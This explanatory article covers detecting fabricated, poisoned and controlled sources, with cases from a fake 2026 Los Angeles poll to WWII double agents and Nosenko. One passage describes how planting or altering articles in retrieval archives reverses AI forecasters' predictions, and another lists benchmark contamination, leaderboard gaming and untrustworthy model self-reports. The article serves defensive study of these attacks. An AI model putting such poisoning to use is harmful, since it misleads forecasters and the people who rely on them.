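# Detecting fabricated or poisoned information sources in AI evaluation and forecasting

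## What fabricated and poisoned sources are

Forecasters put probabilities on future events, and evaluators of AI systems measure what those systems can do. Both rely on material they cannot fully check, such as news reports, datasets, published scores, and companies' claims about themselves. Some of this material is false because somebody made it up or tampered with it, and someone who does this carefully leaves no contradictions in it. Intelligence services have dealt with such sources for a long time. The problem is now more serious for forecasters because AI systems also read the news and forecast from it.

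In August 2026, a forecaster estimating whether Karen Bass would stay mayor of Los Angeles could have read a new poll from a firm called Median Strategies that showed her nearly 12 points ahead of Nithya Raman in the November runoff. The firm reported a sample of 560 voters, survey dates of July 30 to August 5, and a margin of error of 4.1 points, which is correct for a simple random sample of that size. It explained the lead by saying that about 16% of respondents reported voting for Spencer Pratt in the primary, and that about 85% of those were moving to Bass, whom it described as the more familiar and moderate choice.

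The company behind a poll showing Bass leading Raman admitted, after repeated inquiries from reporters, that there was no survey, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poll showing Bass leading Raman by double digits was bogus, company says* (2026). By then the California Post had run a headline about Pratt's voters and the Bass campaign had posted the result.

AP's *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (2026) reports that the New York Times and the polling site FiftyPlusOne left Median's polls out of their databases because the firm had not disclosed basic facts, such as who ran it, and did not answer questions. The results themselves had not revealed that the polls were fake, and FiftyPlusOne's head of research conceded that the polls might have been included if the firm had given plausible answers to her questions. KERA News' *What a fake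 poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that a spokesman for Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events, said its prices "barely reacted", but Kalshi has an obvious interest in saying so.

### Fabricated, poisoned and controlled sources

A **fabricated source** is one whose reports are made up, such as the Median poll or an informant with no access to the people he claims to quote. A **poisoned source** is an otherwise genuine source into which someone has inserted false material, such as a real news archive with one planted article or a real dataset with altered rows. A **controlled source** is one whose reports are chosen by an adversary, who may mix true reports with false ones. The usual example is a captured spy who radios home whatever his captors write for him.

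Whether a source counts as fabricated or poisoned can depend on whether "source" means an article or the archive that holds it. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) attacked AI forecasting systems with wholly invented articles and with genuine articles in which they had changed one fact. The invented articles are fabricated sources and the altered ones are poisoned sources, but an article of either kind poisons the archive that holds it.

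A good track record means something different in each case. A fabricator without access has to guess, and will eventually guess wrong. Median, for example, showed a candidate leading the Wisconsin governor's race by more than 20 points, but she lost. The firm published its Los Angeles poll the day after admitting the miss. A poisoned source keeps its good record because nearly everything in it is genuine. If an adversary controls the source, the adversary may have created the good record.

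Honest error is different from fabrication, and US intelligence agencies recorded the two separately in plans they drew up in the 1950s. The plans were for a shared register to weed out "paper mills and fabricators", informants who sold spurious reports. Under the draft procedures in the Intelligence Advisory Committee's *Interagency Source Registry* (1957), an agency that dropped an informant would record the reason as a number, with separate numbers for "ineptitude" and fabrication. If a fabricator seemed likely to go on selling, a notice "burning" him would go to other agencies and friendly foreign services. An earlier draft also asked for a list of every report the agency had already circulated from him. Such a list is useful because a fabricator's whole output is suspect, whereas some of an inept informant's reports may still be good.

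Real cases can be harder to classify than the codes suggest. In 2025, traders on Polymarket, another prediction market, were betting on whether the company Strategy would sell any of its bitcoin by the end of the year. The odds jumped from 3% to as high as 45% in one morning. The data behind the jump were genuine. Protos' *Traders earned 10x on fake news that Strategy sold bitcoin* reports that an analytics site displayed bitcoin transfers in red, and readers mistook them for sales. But Protos also traces the rumour to a "disingenuous claim" based on a screenshot of that page, so the rumour came partly from a misreading and partly from someone promoting it.

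Unlike a fabricated source, a biased source has real access to information but slants what it reports, like a campaign that polls real voters and then assumes the turnout it hopes for. Language models also produce false statements that nobody intended, such as a citation to a paper that does not exist. These errors can do as much damage as a lie if a reader repeats them, but a fabricator also chooses which question to mislead people about and in which direction.

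### Denial and deception

Intelligence analysts use two broader terms, *denial* and *deception*. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020), by a former CIA analyst, defines denial as activities that eliminate, impair, degrade or neutralize the other side's collection of intelligence. It defines deception as manipulating collection, analysis or public opinion by introducing "false, misleading, or even true but tailored information" to influence the judgments of analysts or the people they serve. The definition explicitly covers open sources such as social media.

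The Soviet Union combined the two at its underground command posts near Chekov and Sharapovo. The builders hid their wartime purpose and made the sites look like research facilities to American satellites. In the early 1980s, US Air Force analysts worked out what the sites were by comparing ten years of images and looking for anomalies.

Fact-checking can miss the "true but tailored" sources that the definition includes. Suppose a company runs twenty tests of its AI model and publishes the three that went well, hoping readers will take them as typical. Every published figure is correct, so a reader who checks all three will find no errors. Only intent separates this from ordinary bias, and outsiders usually cannot see intent.

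People also find it hard to notice what is missing. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, describes an experiment with "fault trees", diagrams of everything that can go wrong in a complex system. Experts who received an incomplete tree failed to notice gaps that should have been easy to spot, and their judgments suffered. Heuer advises analysts to ask what they would expect to observe if a hypothesis were true, how likely it is that they could have observed it, and what follows if it is not there.

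### Where a false source can enter

AI forecasters are most exposed to attack through the news, which they reach by **retrieval**. A language model has no knowledge of events after its training, so a forecasting system searches an archive or the web for articles related to the question and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. The simplest systems search once, while more elaborate ones run several AI agents that search separately, then combine the agents' forecasts. These systems search paid press-release wires and low-reputation outlets as well as major publishers, so an attacker needs only a way to publish, not access to the model. In Zhang and Stadie's tests of a simple system, adding a fabricated article to the model's input reversed 74% to 82% of the forecasts that had contradicted the article. This share is called the reversal rate.

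Press coverage can then make one false source look like several. After the Los Angeles poll collapsed, the Bass campaign defended itself to AP by saying that multiple news outlets had reported on the poll, but those reports all had the same origin. Agreement from a second source is *corroboration*. It counts as new evidence only to the extent that the second source is *independent*, meaning that neither source copied the other and no common origin or controller explains why they agree.

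Fabricated information can also enter through research data. In November 2024 a doctoral student at MIT posted a paper on what happened when a company with over 1,000 researchers adopted AI. According to the news site The Decoder, the paper claimed that the company produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. Someone forecasting AI's effect on science would want figures like these. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that two leading economists praised the paper and that the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service referred to it.

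Six months after the paper appeared, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". (*Provenance* is the record of where an item came from, who handled it and what they changed.) The outcome of MIT's review is confidential, so nobody outside the university can say for certain that the student invented the data. Either way, the paper should not influence a forecaster's estimates. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists whom the paper acknowledged, said they went public because it was already affecting projections.

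Someone can also make a good forecast score badly by tampering with the question's *resolution source*. This is the publication, dataset or instrument that each question's writers must name in advance to decide the answer.

Evaluations of AI have entry points of their own:

- A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. If the questions or answers are in a model's training data (*benchmark contamination*), a high score may reflect memory more than ability. This can happen without anybody planning it.
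- A leaderboard ranks models by test scores or by users' votes, and people can game either one by choosing what to submit or by voting in bulk.
- A developer's own figure often comes from a test that outsiders cannot rerun.
- A model's own report, such as its account of how it solved a task, is the output of the very system under test.

### Why consistency and plausibility do not expose a good fabrication

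Contradictions expose careless fabricators, but careful ones look for contradictions and remove them first. Zhang and Stadie put their invented articles through checks on writing style and a human review. They also tested the articles written for prediction-market questions for agreement with genuine news from the same weeks, and removed anything that clashed before a forecaster saw it. A reader therefore learns very little from finding that such an article fits the other news.

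Genuine evidence is not selected this way, and it is often less consistent. For example, two honest polls of the same race will differ. Readers tend to trust genuine evidence less because of these inconsistencies. Heuer cites research in which people had more confidence in a small body of consistent evidence than in a larger body with some inconsistencies.

Plausibility is also a weak test because it measures fit with what the reader already believes. Heuer's central conclusion is that reinforcing a target's beliefs is far easier than changing them. He draws on the historian Barton Whaley, who studied 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception worked in 91% of the cases where someone tried it, and 79% of the cases exploited the victim's preconceptions. The general success rate is probably lower than 91%, because failed deceptions leave less evidence for historians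 to find.

Whaley also found ten cases in which detailed plans for an attack reached the enemy beforehand. Five were fakes and five were real leaks. The enemy accepted all five fakes and rejected four of the five genuine plans, so it judged one case in ten correctly. Ten cases are far too few to give a rate, but they are evidence against the idea that an experienced reader can sense which plans are fake, and against general suspicion as a remedy. According to Heuer, a more suspicious analyst rejects whatever fits badly with expectations, so if the deceiver has catered to those expectations, the analyst rejects the genuine item.

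### The likelihood ratio and the base rate

A better test than "does this sound true?" is to ask how often a report like this would turn up if the claim were false. The **likelihood ratio** puts a number on it: the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the report carries no information. The **base rate** is how often claims of this kind are true in general, before anyone reads the report. The two combine by multiplication:

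odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader is assessing the claim that a regulator has quietly opened an investigation into a company. Out of 1,000 comparable cases, there is an investigation in 100, so the base rate is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A plausible article about it appears in 90 of those 100. How strongly an article supports the claim then depends on how often one appears in the other 900 cases. If someone profits from the rumour and plants an article most of the time, whether or not there is an investigation, the left-hand column below applies. If articles on the subject come only from reporters who occasionally make mistakes, the right-hand column applies.

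| | Someone plants such articles | Only honest mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| True cases with an article (of 100) | 90 | 90 |
| False cases with an article (of 900) | 720 | 9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125 | 0.90 / 0.01 = 90 |
| Chance that the claim is true, given the article | 90 / 810 = 11% | 90 / 99 = 91% |

In the left column, the article should move the reader from 10% to 11%, but its text could be identical in both columns, so close reading will not reveal which one applies. That depends on who could have placed the article and why. The forecaster usually does not know which column applies and has to assign a probability to each. The *control probability* is the probability, before one reads the report, that the source is fabricated, poisoned or controlled on the matter in question.

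The base rate matters even when the source is good. If such a claim is true in only one case in 1,000, a likelihood ratio of 90 raises its probability to only about 8%. Base rates for deception are hard to find, and Heuer warns that memory is a poor guide to them, because famous deceptions come to mind more easily than the many occasions when nobody tried to deceive. He also writes that people tend to either accept or reject a doubtful source outright, and if they accept it, they reason as though an 80% reliable report were certain.

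### The Brier score

The damage a false source does can be measured by how much it worsens forecasts. Forecasts are usually scored with the **Brier score**, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster's score is the average over many questions. Answering 50% to everything always gives 0.25. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu (2026) showed AI forecasters built on small open models five planted false articles per question, and their score went from 0.18 to 0.37, worse than if they had ignored the news and answered 50% every time.

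## Double agents in the Second World War

In 1944 the German high command had the same problem as Lu's forecasters. It received many reports from Britain that agreed with one another, and its enemy had written most of them. The agents supposedly worked for the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, but they took their orders from MI5, the British security service. J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian who chaired the committee that approved the agents' messages, claims in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972) that the British "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". He wrote the book in 1945 as an internal report, using the files, so it is well informed, but he was describing his own success.

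### How the British built up trust

After France fell in June 1940, few people could enter Britain, and MI5 could watch the routes that remained. It caught most German agents soon after they landed, partly because British codebreakers were reading the Abwehr's radio messages. According to a 2009 article on HistoryNet, decrypts led directly to the capture of 7 of the 23 agents Germany sent in 1941. Some captured agents changed sides to save their lives. Other people let the Germans recruit them and then reported to the British. MI5 also invented agents, whom Masterman calls "notional", and by the end of the war he preferred them for deception.

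A controlled agent had to send a great deal of true information before the Germans would believe his lies. From January 1941 the Twenty Committee (twenty in Roman numerals is XX, a double cross) met every week to decide which true information Britain could risk giving them. It also compared the agents' messages to prevent them from contradicting each other on easily checked facts or sounding alike, since either might make the Germans suspicious. If the Germans told an agent to report on factories in Wolverhampton, he or a stand-in went there and looked around as cautiously as a real spy would, so that his report had the gaps a real spy's report would have.

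The committee learned not to rely on agents with important friends. A seaman or a wireless operator was often more useful. A German staff officer gave little weight to something a cabinet minister had supposedly let slip. He wanted facts, such as news that a division had received arctic equipment, so the British supplied them and let him draw the false conclusion himself.

MI5 could find out what the Germans believed, whereas most fabricators have to guess what their readers believe. Abwehr stations repeated the agents' reports to headquarters by radio, and British codebreakers decrypted 140,000 of the Abwehr's Enigma messages. The Germans paid their agents in Britain about £85,000 between 1940 and 1945, and Masterman treated an agent's pay as a rough measure of how far they trusted him.

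### GARBO in Lisbon

The most successful of the agents, the Spaniard Juan Pujol, began as a fabricated source and became a controlled one. In January 1941 he offered to spy for Britain. The British turned him down, so he persuaded the Germans in Madrid to send him to England as their spy, intending to double-cross them. He set out in July but went only as far as Lisbon. For nine months he wrote letters from there as though he were in England, explaining the Portuguese postmarks by inventing an airline employee who carried his mail.

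He worked from a guidebook, a map of England and an out-of-date railway timetable. If the timetable showed that a line was busy, he reported new barbed wire and pillboxes along it. He also used the Germans' questions. When they asked whether armoured units were moving south through Hertfordshire and Bedfordshire, he waited a little and then reported similar units passing south through Guildford. He invented three sub-agents, in Glasgow, Liverpool and the west country.

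Anyone who knew Britain could have found mistakes in these letters. Pujol could not convert pence into shillings, so his sub-agents' expense claims were muddled. In a report supposedly sent from Glasgow, he wrote that men there would do anything for "a liter of wine".

In February 1942 the British came across Pujol's reports in decrypted messages from Madrid to Berlin. They could tell that the reports were false because none of the convoys he described matched a real sailing. But the reports did match the story a Spaniard had told a British officer a few months earlier, when the British had again turned him away. Pujol did not know that the British could read the Abwehr's messages, so he could not have fitted his story to the decrypts.

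On 2 April they decrypted his report of a convoy about to leave Liverpool for Malta, and then orders sending German units to intercept it. The convoy did not exist. MI5 smuggled him into England later that month and gave him the code name GARBO, but the British still checked him in person. Spartacus Educational's *Juan Pujol (GARBO)* quotes an MI6 officer named Bristow, who translated the messages Pujol had sent to the Abwehr, had eight days to interrogate him, and concluded that he was genuine.

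The Germans could also have learned something from the Malta convoy, which never appeared, but they continued to trust Pujol. A failed search can have innocent explanations, such as ships sailing late or changing course, so one miss should lower confidence in a source only a little. If someone keeps count, repeated misses should lower it further.

### The Normandy deception

In England, GARBO and his case officer, Tomás Harris, expanded the network to nearly 30 imaginary sub-agents. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, the two men wrote 315 letters, averaging 2,000 words each, to give the Germans as much "confusing bulk" as possible. MI5 also cites the official history's judgment that these reports so flooded the Germans in Spain that they made no further attempt to infiltrate Britain. Because the Germans had so many apparently good reports, they stopped looking for a source that might have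 contradicted them.

By 1944 the agents' main task was to protect the invasion of France. The Allies planned to land in Normandy and wanted the Germans to expect the main attack farther up the coast, in the Pas de Calais. The agents reported troop sightings from which the Germans could piece together a largely imaginary First United States Army Group, or FUSAG, in south-east England. Fake radio traffic and dummy landing craft supported the reports. The Allies later captured a German map of Allied forces, dated 15 May 1944, that showed the imaginary units.

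Early on 6 June GARBO radioed that the invasion was imminent. The warning came too late to help the defenders, but it raised his standing. Three days later he reported that the Allies had had 75 divisions in Britain on D-Day (the real number was about 50) and that none of FUSAG's was fighting in Normandy. He concluded that the landing was "a large scale diversionary operation" (quoted in The Local) and that the real attack would come in the Pas de Calais.

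Masterman reports that two panzer divisions moved towards the Pas de Calais immediately afterwards, and that the Germans recalled an infantry division that was probably heading for the beachhead. Some seven divisions that the Allies had expected to meet in Normandy stayed where they were for two weeks.

### Why the German checks failed

An Abwehr officer could compare one agent's reports with another's, but agreement between them was very weak evidence because the agents all answered to the same committee. New spies often arrived in Britain with the name of an emergency contact, who was almost always an agent MI5 already controlled.

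The Germans had a rival source called OSTRO, who worked from Spain or Portugal and claimed to have agents in England. He was independent of MI5, but he made up his reports from rumour and guesswork. The Twenty Committee still feared that he might name Normandy by luck, and it considered schemes for eliminating him.

Questioning prisoners was a better check, but it ended up strengthening the deception. As real Allied divisions crossed to France, the Germans learned from prisoners that the agents had described those divisions correctly. They then trusted the agents' reports about troops still in England just as much, although many of those troops did not exist and prisoners could confirm only the true information the British had included.

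Aerial photographs could have shown whether the camps and tanks the agents reported were really there. But by 1944 few German aircraft could reach southern England and return, and those that did might photograph dummy landing craft.

The dummies also gave agents an excuse when their warnings proved false. The British repeatedly had agents warn of an invasion of Norway and expected each time to lose the agent when nothing happened. But the Abwehr decided that the agent had exaggerated, the Allies had changed their plans, or dummy craft had fooled him.

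In May 1944 a double agent code-named BRONX telegraphed her bank in Lisbon for £50 for her dentist, a prearranged code telling the Germans that the Allies would land in the Bay of Biscay in about a month. No landing took place there, yet in March 1945 the Germans sent her a new version of the code, in which £30 meant a landing south of Sweden and £40 meant one in Norway. The Germans also kept believing in an agent whom MI5 ran badly on purpose. MI5 had hoped that they would see through him, take his blunders as typical of a controlled agent and trust its other agents more.

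Much of this credulity came from the way the Abwehr rewarded its officers. Any officer could recruit and run agents, and his prestige, and presumably his income, depended on how good they seemed. The officer who knew a case best therefore had the most to lose by exposing it, and he defended his agent when Berlin had doubts.

The Abwehr suspected the wrong people. MI5 tried to steer promising recruits to it and almost always failed, because German officers preferred agents they had found themselves. In effect, the officers assigned a high probability of enemy control to strangers and a probability close to zero to agents they had found.

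German scrutiny of GARBO weakened with time. In 1941 the Madrid station told him it did not want third-hand information. By February 1944 its head, Karl Kühlenthal, wrote that he found everything so perfect that he had almost nothing to say about GARBO's arrangements. One Abwehr officer told interrogators after the war that a controlled agent was better than no agent.

### How far the German command believed the reports

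Historians disagree about how much the deception mattered. The usual story is that GARBO's reports kept the German 15th Army in the Pas de Calais while the Allies established themselves in Normandy. A HistoryNet column casts doubt on this and cites Mary Kathryn Barbier's book *D-Day Deception*. According to a notice of the book by the bookseller Akademibokhandeln, she judges the deception's impact "to be minimal". In support of the usual story, the Federation of American Scientists' *Fortitude South* reports that Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, cited GARBO's reports in accounts of his meetings with Field Marshal Keitel, the head of the armed forces high command.

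The captured map and the record of a telephone call on 9 June are good evidence that the Germans believed in the imaginary army. In the call, Field Marshal Rommel dismissed the Seventh Army's anxiety about Cherbourg because the high command expected a big landing higher up the coast.

It is harder to show that the agents' reports kept the divisions in place. The Pas de Calais offers the shortest crossing from England, so the Germans had reason to expect an attack there anyway. According to press reports, General Jodl, the high command's chief of operations, said the divisions there were partly protecting V-weapon sites. Masterman mentions these reports but does not fully trust them. He declines to say how much of the effect came from the agents and how much from the fake radio traffic.

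Barbier argues that the Allies could have won in Normandy without the deception. She may be right, but the German map was still wrong, and none of the checks corrected it.

### The Dutch network and its missing security checks

The Germans ran a similar operation in the occupied Netherlands, known as the *Englandspiel*, or "England game". It targeted Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), which sent British-trained agents into occupied Europe. In March 1942 the Germans captured an SOE radio operator, Huub Lauwers, and made him transmit under supervision.

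Lauwers had agreed with London to make a deliberate mistake at a set place in each message as a security check. If the mistake was missing, London should conclude that he was under enemy control. He left it out, but London replied as usual and sent more agents, and the Germans were waiting for them when they landed. The Germans captured about fifty agents in this way and killed most of them.

SOE's officers had some excuse, because free operators working in a hurry also forgot their checks, and poor reception garbled others. Suppose a free operator omits the check in 20% of messages and a captured one omits it in 80%. A single missing check then multiplies the odds of capture by 4. Five in a row would multiply them by 4⁵, or 1,024, if the omissions were independent. The right figure is much lower, because a careless operator omits checks repeatedly. But SOE could have compared the suspect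 messages with those Lauwers had sent before his arrest to see whether he was usually careless.

The Germans gave similar signals to their own agents, including Eddie Chapman (code-named ZIGZAG), a British safe-blower whom they trained and dropped by parachute near Ely in December 1942. *A Game of Human Chess* (Sharma, 2015) reproduces his code. Five Fs at the start of a message meant that he was free, and he was to leave them out if he was under pressure. The signal failed because Chapman explained it to his British interrogators, and MI5 then knew what to send. In the Netherlands, by contrast, the captured agent kept his check secret and it worked, but the people who received the warning did nothing about it.

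Personal questions have the same weakness as the five Fs. The Germans once asked an agent how his late grandmother's estate had been divided, and MI5 could not have invented the answer. By then the agent was willingly helping the British, so he supplied it. The Germans could confirm from his reply that they were writing to the right man, but not who was directing him.

### What an outside analyst could have tested

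An analyst could have asked someone who had lived in Britain to read the Lisbon letters, and counted how many of the reported convoys ever appeared. He could also have asked Pujol for details that the Germans could already verify and that were easy to get in Glasgow but hard to get in Lisbon.

Once MI5 was supplying the details, such questions would have been much less useful. It would have been more revealing to check whether GARBO had ever told the Germans something that seriously hurt Britain, in time for them to act on it. An analyst could have listed his most important reports with the date each arrived, the date of the event and what Germany could have done in between, which would have made the D-Day warning look much less impressive.

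An analyst could also have looked for agents who stopped reporting at suspicious times. In 1942 GARBO's fictitious sub-agent in Liverpool would have seen too much of the preparations for the Allied landings in North Africa, so MI5 invented a lingering illness for him and then his death. It placed an obituary in the *Liverpool Daily Post*, and the Germans sent their sympathy to the widow. Anyone who checked the newspaper would have found the notice, but the timing of the illness was suspicious.

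The Germans could have run physical checks on the radio signals. In Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios*, a private researcher asks why the British never seemed to locate agents who stayed on the air for hours, when the Germans were tracking down secret radios in Europe. HistoryNet reports that MI5 replaced GARBO's 3-watt German set with a 600-watt American one. A listening station in Madrid might have noticed the increase in power, although reception varies too much for a strong signal to prove anything by itself.

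Masterman was more worried about defectors. If an Abwehr officer who knew the agents' names defected to the British, the Germans would expect MI5 to arrest those agents, and any who kept reporting would reveal that they were working for the British. In May 1944 the Germans seized an officer code-named ARTIST, who had been secretly helping the British and could have exposed several agents under interrogation. The Germans had not unravelled his case by D-Day.

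SOE had other warning signs about the Dutch network besides the missing checks. Leo Marks, who ran its codes section, recalled after the war that the Dutch agents never made the coding mistakes that agents elsewhere routinely made. He also said that he had a British operator sign off with "HH", for *Heil Hitler*, as German operators did, and that the operator at the other end immediately replied "HH".

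The most direct test was to bring an agent home and talk to him. London asked for this, but the Germans operating the captured radios always gave a reason why it was impossible. Two of the captured agents escaped in August 1943, reached Switzerland that autumn and reported what had happened. The Germans used the radios to warn London that the two men had gone over to the Gestapo, and the British authorities locked them up when they arrived in Britain.

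## Deciding which sources to check and testing them with known answers

The Abwehr and SOE received more messages than they could check, and forecasters have the same problem. A forecast may rely on thirty articles and a few datasets, and checking one article properly can take an afternoon. The first step is to work out where a check could change the forecast, which depends on each source's control probability and on how far the forecast would move without that source.

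### What a small control probability does to a forecast

In the earlier example of the regulator, with its base rate of 10%, the article had a likelihood ratio of 90 if only honest mistakes could have produced it and 1.125 if someone plants such articles most of the time. With a control probability of *c*, the ratio becomes:

likelihood ratio = 0.9 / (0.01 × (1 − c) + 0.8 × c)

| Control probability | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an investigation, given the article |
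|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 50 | 85% |
| 5% | 18 | 67% |
| 20% | 5.4 | 37% |
| 50% | 2.2 | 20% |

A 5% chance of planting removes four-fifths of the article's weight, because a planter often produces articles when nothing happened. Any value of *c* is partly a guess, but the forecast falls from 85% to 37% as *c* rises from 1% to 20%, so it is worth some work to find out which value is closer to the truth.

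Suppose the question is "Will the regulator open an investigation into the company by 31 December?" and the forecaster has four sources. The numbers below are invented, and each row covers one source, considered alone.

| Source | Control probability | Forecast with it | Forecast without it | Probability × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article on a little-known site saying that an investigation has begun | 20% | 91% | 10% | 16 points |
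| The company's denial | 50% | 9% | 10% | 0.5 points |
| A spreadsheet of past investigations, used for the base rate | 2% | 10% | 20% | 0.2 points |
| The regulator's public register, showing no open case | 1% | 4% | 10% | 0.06 points |

The last column is a rough guide to where the effort should go. The forecaster trusts the company least, but checking its denial is almost pointless, since it would probably deny an investigation whether or not there was one. Nearly all the effort should go to the article. The time a check takes also matters. Reloading the register takes a minute, so the forecaster may as well do it.

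### The deception checklist

Intelligence analysts have a standard checklist for estimating how likely deception is. It starts with motive, opportunity and means, which IrregularChat Wiki's *Deception Detection* abbreviates as MOM.

Anyone who has bet against the company's shares would gain if forecasters believed the article, and so would a trader holding contracts on this question. Such a motive is a reason to look further, but not much more. In a secret 1987 study of a suspected false defector, which Clark reproduces in *The Fallacies of Howard J. Osborn and Richards J. Heuer, et al*, Heuer points out that most people have the motive, opportunity and means to cheat on their taxes, yet don't.

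**Opportunity and means.** Opportunity depends on whether those people could have put the article where forecasters would read it before the question closed. If the site accepts paid posts, almost anyone could have. Lack of means once ruled out many suspects, because a convincing false report took skill. Language models have made this test much less useful for written articles, though it still matters for a satellite image or a government dataset.

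Forecasters should check whether anyone has planted stories about the same company, or on the same prediction market, before. According to Heuer, a case for deception needs evidence that the opponent makes a habit of it. Forecasters should count the times someone could have planted a story and apparently did not, as well as the famous hoaxes. If the opponent is new, the absence of past deception is only weak evidence that they are honest now.

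Forecasters should consider how easily someone could manipulate a source, because an honest reporter can pass on a lie. If an article about a regulator's letter relies on "a person familiar with the matter", the forecaster needs to know whether that person saw the letter or heard about it from someone else. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a training manual for American analysts, tells them to ask about a source's access, history and motives, and whether the officer who wrote the report added opinions or misunderstood the source. Those questions are harder to answer when another organisation controls access to the source.

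For **evaluation of the evidence**, the forecaster looks for other signs that should be visible if the investigation is real. The company may have hired outside lawyers, and its next quarterly report may have to disclose the matter. The forecaster checks the details that matter to the question, since a fabricator can get incidental details right, such as the company's address. This part of the checklist also covers translation and transcription errors.

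Suppose the site sells posts, its writer has no earlier articles, and heavy betting on an investigation began the day before publication. The forecaster might raise the control probability from 20% to 50%, which lowers the forecast from 37% to 20%. If instead the writer has covered the regulator for years and shows the forecaster the letter, the forecaster might lower the control probability to 1%, which raises the forecast to 85%.

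### How the checklist misled the CIA about Nosenko

The suspected defector in Heuer's study was Yuriy Nosenko, a KGB officer who offered his services to the CIA in Geneva in June 1962. He defected in early 1964, soon after President Kennedy's assassination. He said he had handled the KGB's file on the assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, and that the KGB had nothing to do with the killing. The CIA came to believe that Moscow had sent him. It confined him in April 1964, interrogated him harshly and did not hire him as a consultant until March 1969.

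Nosenko's accusers could answer yes to most of the questions on the checklist. The KGB had placed agents high in the British and West German services, so it might have placed one in the CIA and sent Nosenko to protect that agent. It had used double agents in West Germany to advance the career of its agent there. An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had predicted that the KGB would send someone to discredit him.

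The CIA's interrogators then looked for inconsistencies, and an 835-page report listed hundreds. For example, Nosenko gave three different dates for joining the KGB. Heuer replies that a spy with a prepared life story would have got that date right. Nosenko had been hiding a failed examination in Marxism-Leninism, which had delayed his graduation by a year. Other inconsistencies were the CIA's mistakes. Its officers recorded a code-machine repairman as a "mechanic" and assumed he worked on cars. When Nosenko corrected them, they accused him of changing his story.

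A genuine but boastful defector would have been about as likely as a false one to produce most of these inconsistencies. Their likelihood ratios were therefore close to 1, and a hundred such inconsistencies provide almost no evidence either way. His interrogators held even his confessions of lying against him, because they saw them as attempts to repair a cover story.

Heuer concludes that Nosenko was genuine, though he concedes that Nosenko's account of Oswald remains a mystery. The CIA's Soviet division asked three officers to re-examine the evidence, and one still voted that Nosenko was under KGB control.

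The suspicion spread to about a dozen other sources. According to a chapter of a declassified internal study (CIA, 2019), this kind of analysis made it harder to develop new sources and led officers to doubt information they could have confirmed. The CIA then overcorrected. Bruce writes that the affair left senior operations officers "fiercely unsympathetic" to claims of strategic deception, and that in the 1980s they resisted efforts to study it.

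### Rating the source and the content separately

The Nosenko investigators judged what Nosenko told them by their opinion of him. The Admiralty scale, which NATO forces use, is meant to prevent this by rating each report's source with a letter and its content with a number.

| Source | Content |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by independent sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
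| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: no basis for judging | 6: no basis for judging |

An F means that the source's reliability is unknown, and a 6 means that the claim's accuracy is unknown. Neither is the worst rating. A new website with no record gets an F, and its report of an investigation nobody else has mentioned may get a 6. If a trusted reporter passes on an implausible rumour, the report might be rated B5, with the B for the reporter and the 5 for the rumour.

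Keeping the grades apart makes sense because, as the Defense Intelligence Agency notes, an excellent source may pass on low-quality third-hand information, and a source with a poor record occasionally has something critical. The agency tells analysts to finish checking the information before they consider who supplied it.

In practice the grades tend to move together. *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (Baker, McKendry and Mace, 1968) found that most ratings from a US Army field exercise were matching pairs such as B2 and C3. Reliable sources do report more true things, so this alone does not prove that the raters were confusing the two scales. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) found that Army officers disagreed widely about the probabilities the grades represented and did not treat the scales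 as independent.

A simple precaution is to have one person grade the content with the source's name removed while another grades the source. The scale still has no grade for whether an adversary controls the source, so that probability needs its own column. The Germans could reasonably have given GARBO an A for his true reports and a 1 for agreement with MI5's other agents.

### Why expectations help the deceiver

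Analysts usually start work on a problem while the evidence is still unclear. Heuer thinks this causes trouble because people form impressions quickly and are slow to change them. In an experiment he cites, people who first saw a blurred image had more trouble recognising it even after it became clearer.

Later evidence arrives in small pieces, and no single piece seems important enough to overturn the first impression. An American review of the surprise attack on Israel in 1973 found that analysts had hastily compared each day's report with the previous day's instead of going back over the accumulated evidence. A deceiver who supports what the target already believes can therefore survive leaks, because the target explains away each contradictory item as it arrives.

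Collecting more evidence may make a forecaster more confident without making the forecast more accurate. Heuer cites research in which this generally happened to analysts, because they fitted the new information into the view they already held.

Exposing a false source may not undo its influence. Heuer describes an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones. The experimenters told some that they were doing well and others that they were doing badly, regardless of their answers. They later explained that the feedback had been fake, but the participants went on believing it. When a forecaster discovers a false article, it is therefore better to delete it and estimate again from the remaining evidence than to adjust the current forecast, preferably with someone who never read the article. Heuer suggests rethinking from scratch, though he admits that no experiment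 showed it would work.

Giving more weight to surprising reports might help analysts catch real warnings, but it could also cause false alarms. Abraham Ben-Zvi, a political scientist whom Heuer discusses, studied five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor, and found that in every case analysts had discounted specific warnings because they conflicted with settled assumptions. Ben-Zvi chose only cases in which an attack came. Heuer objects that he left out the alarming reports that analysts had rightly ignored, so his study cannot show how many false alarms this approach would cause.

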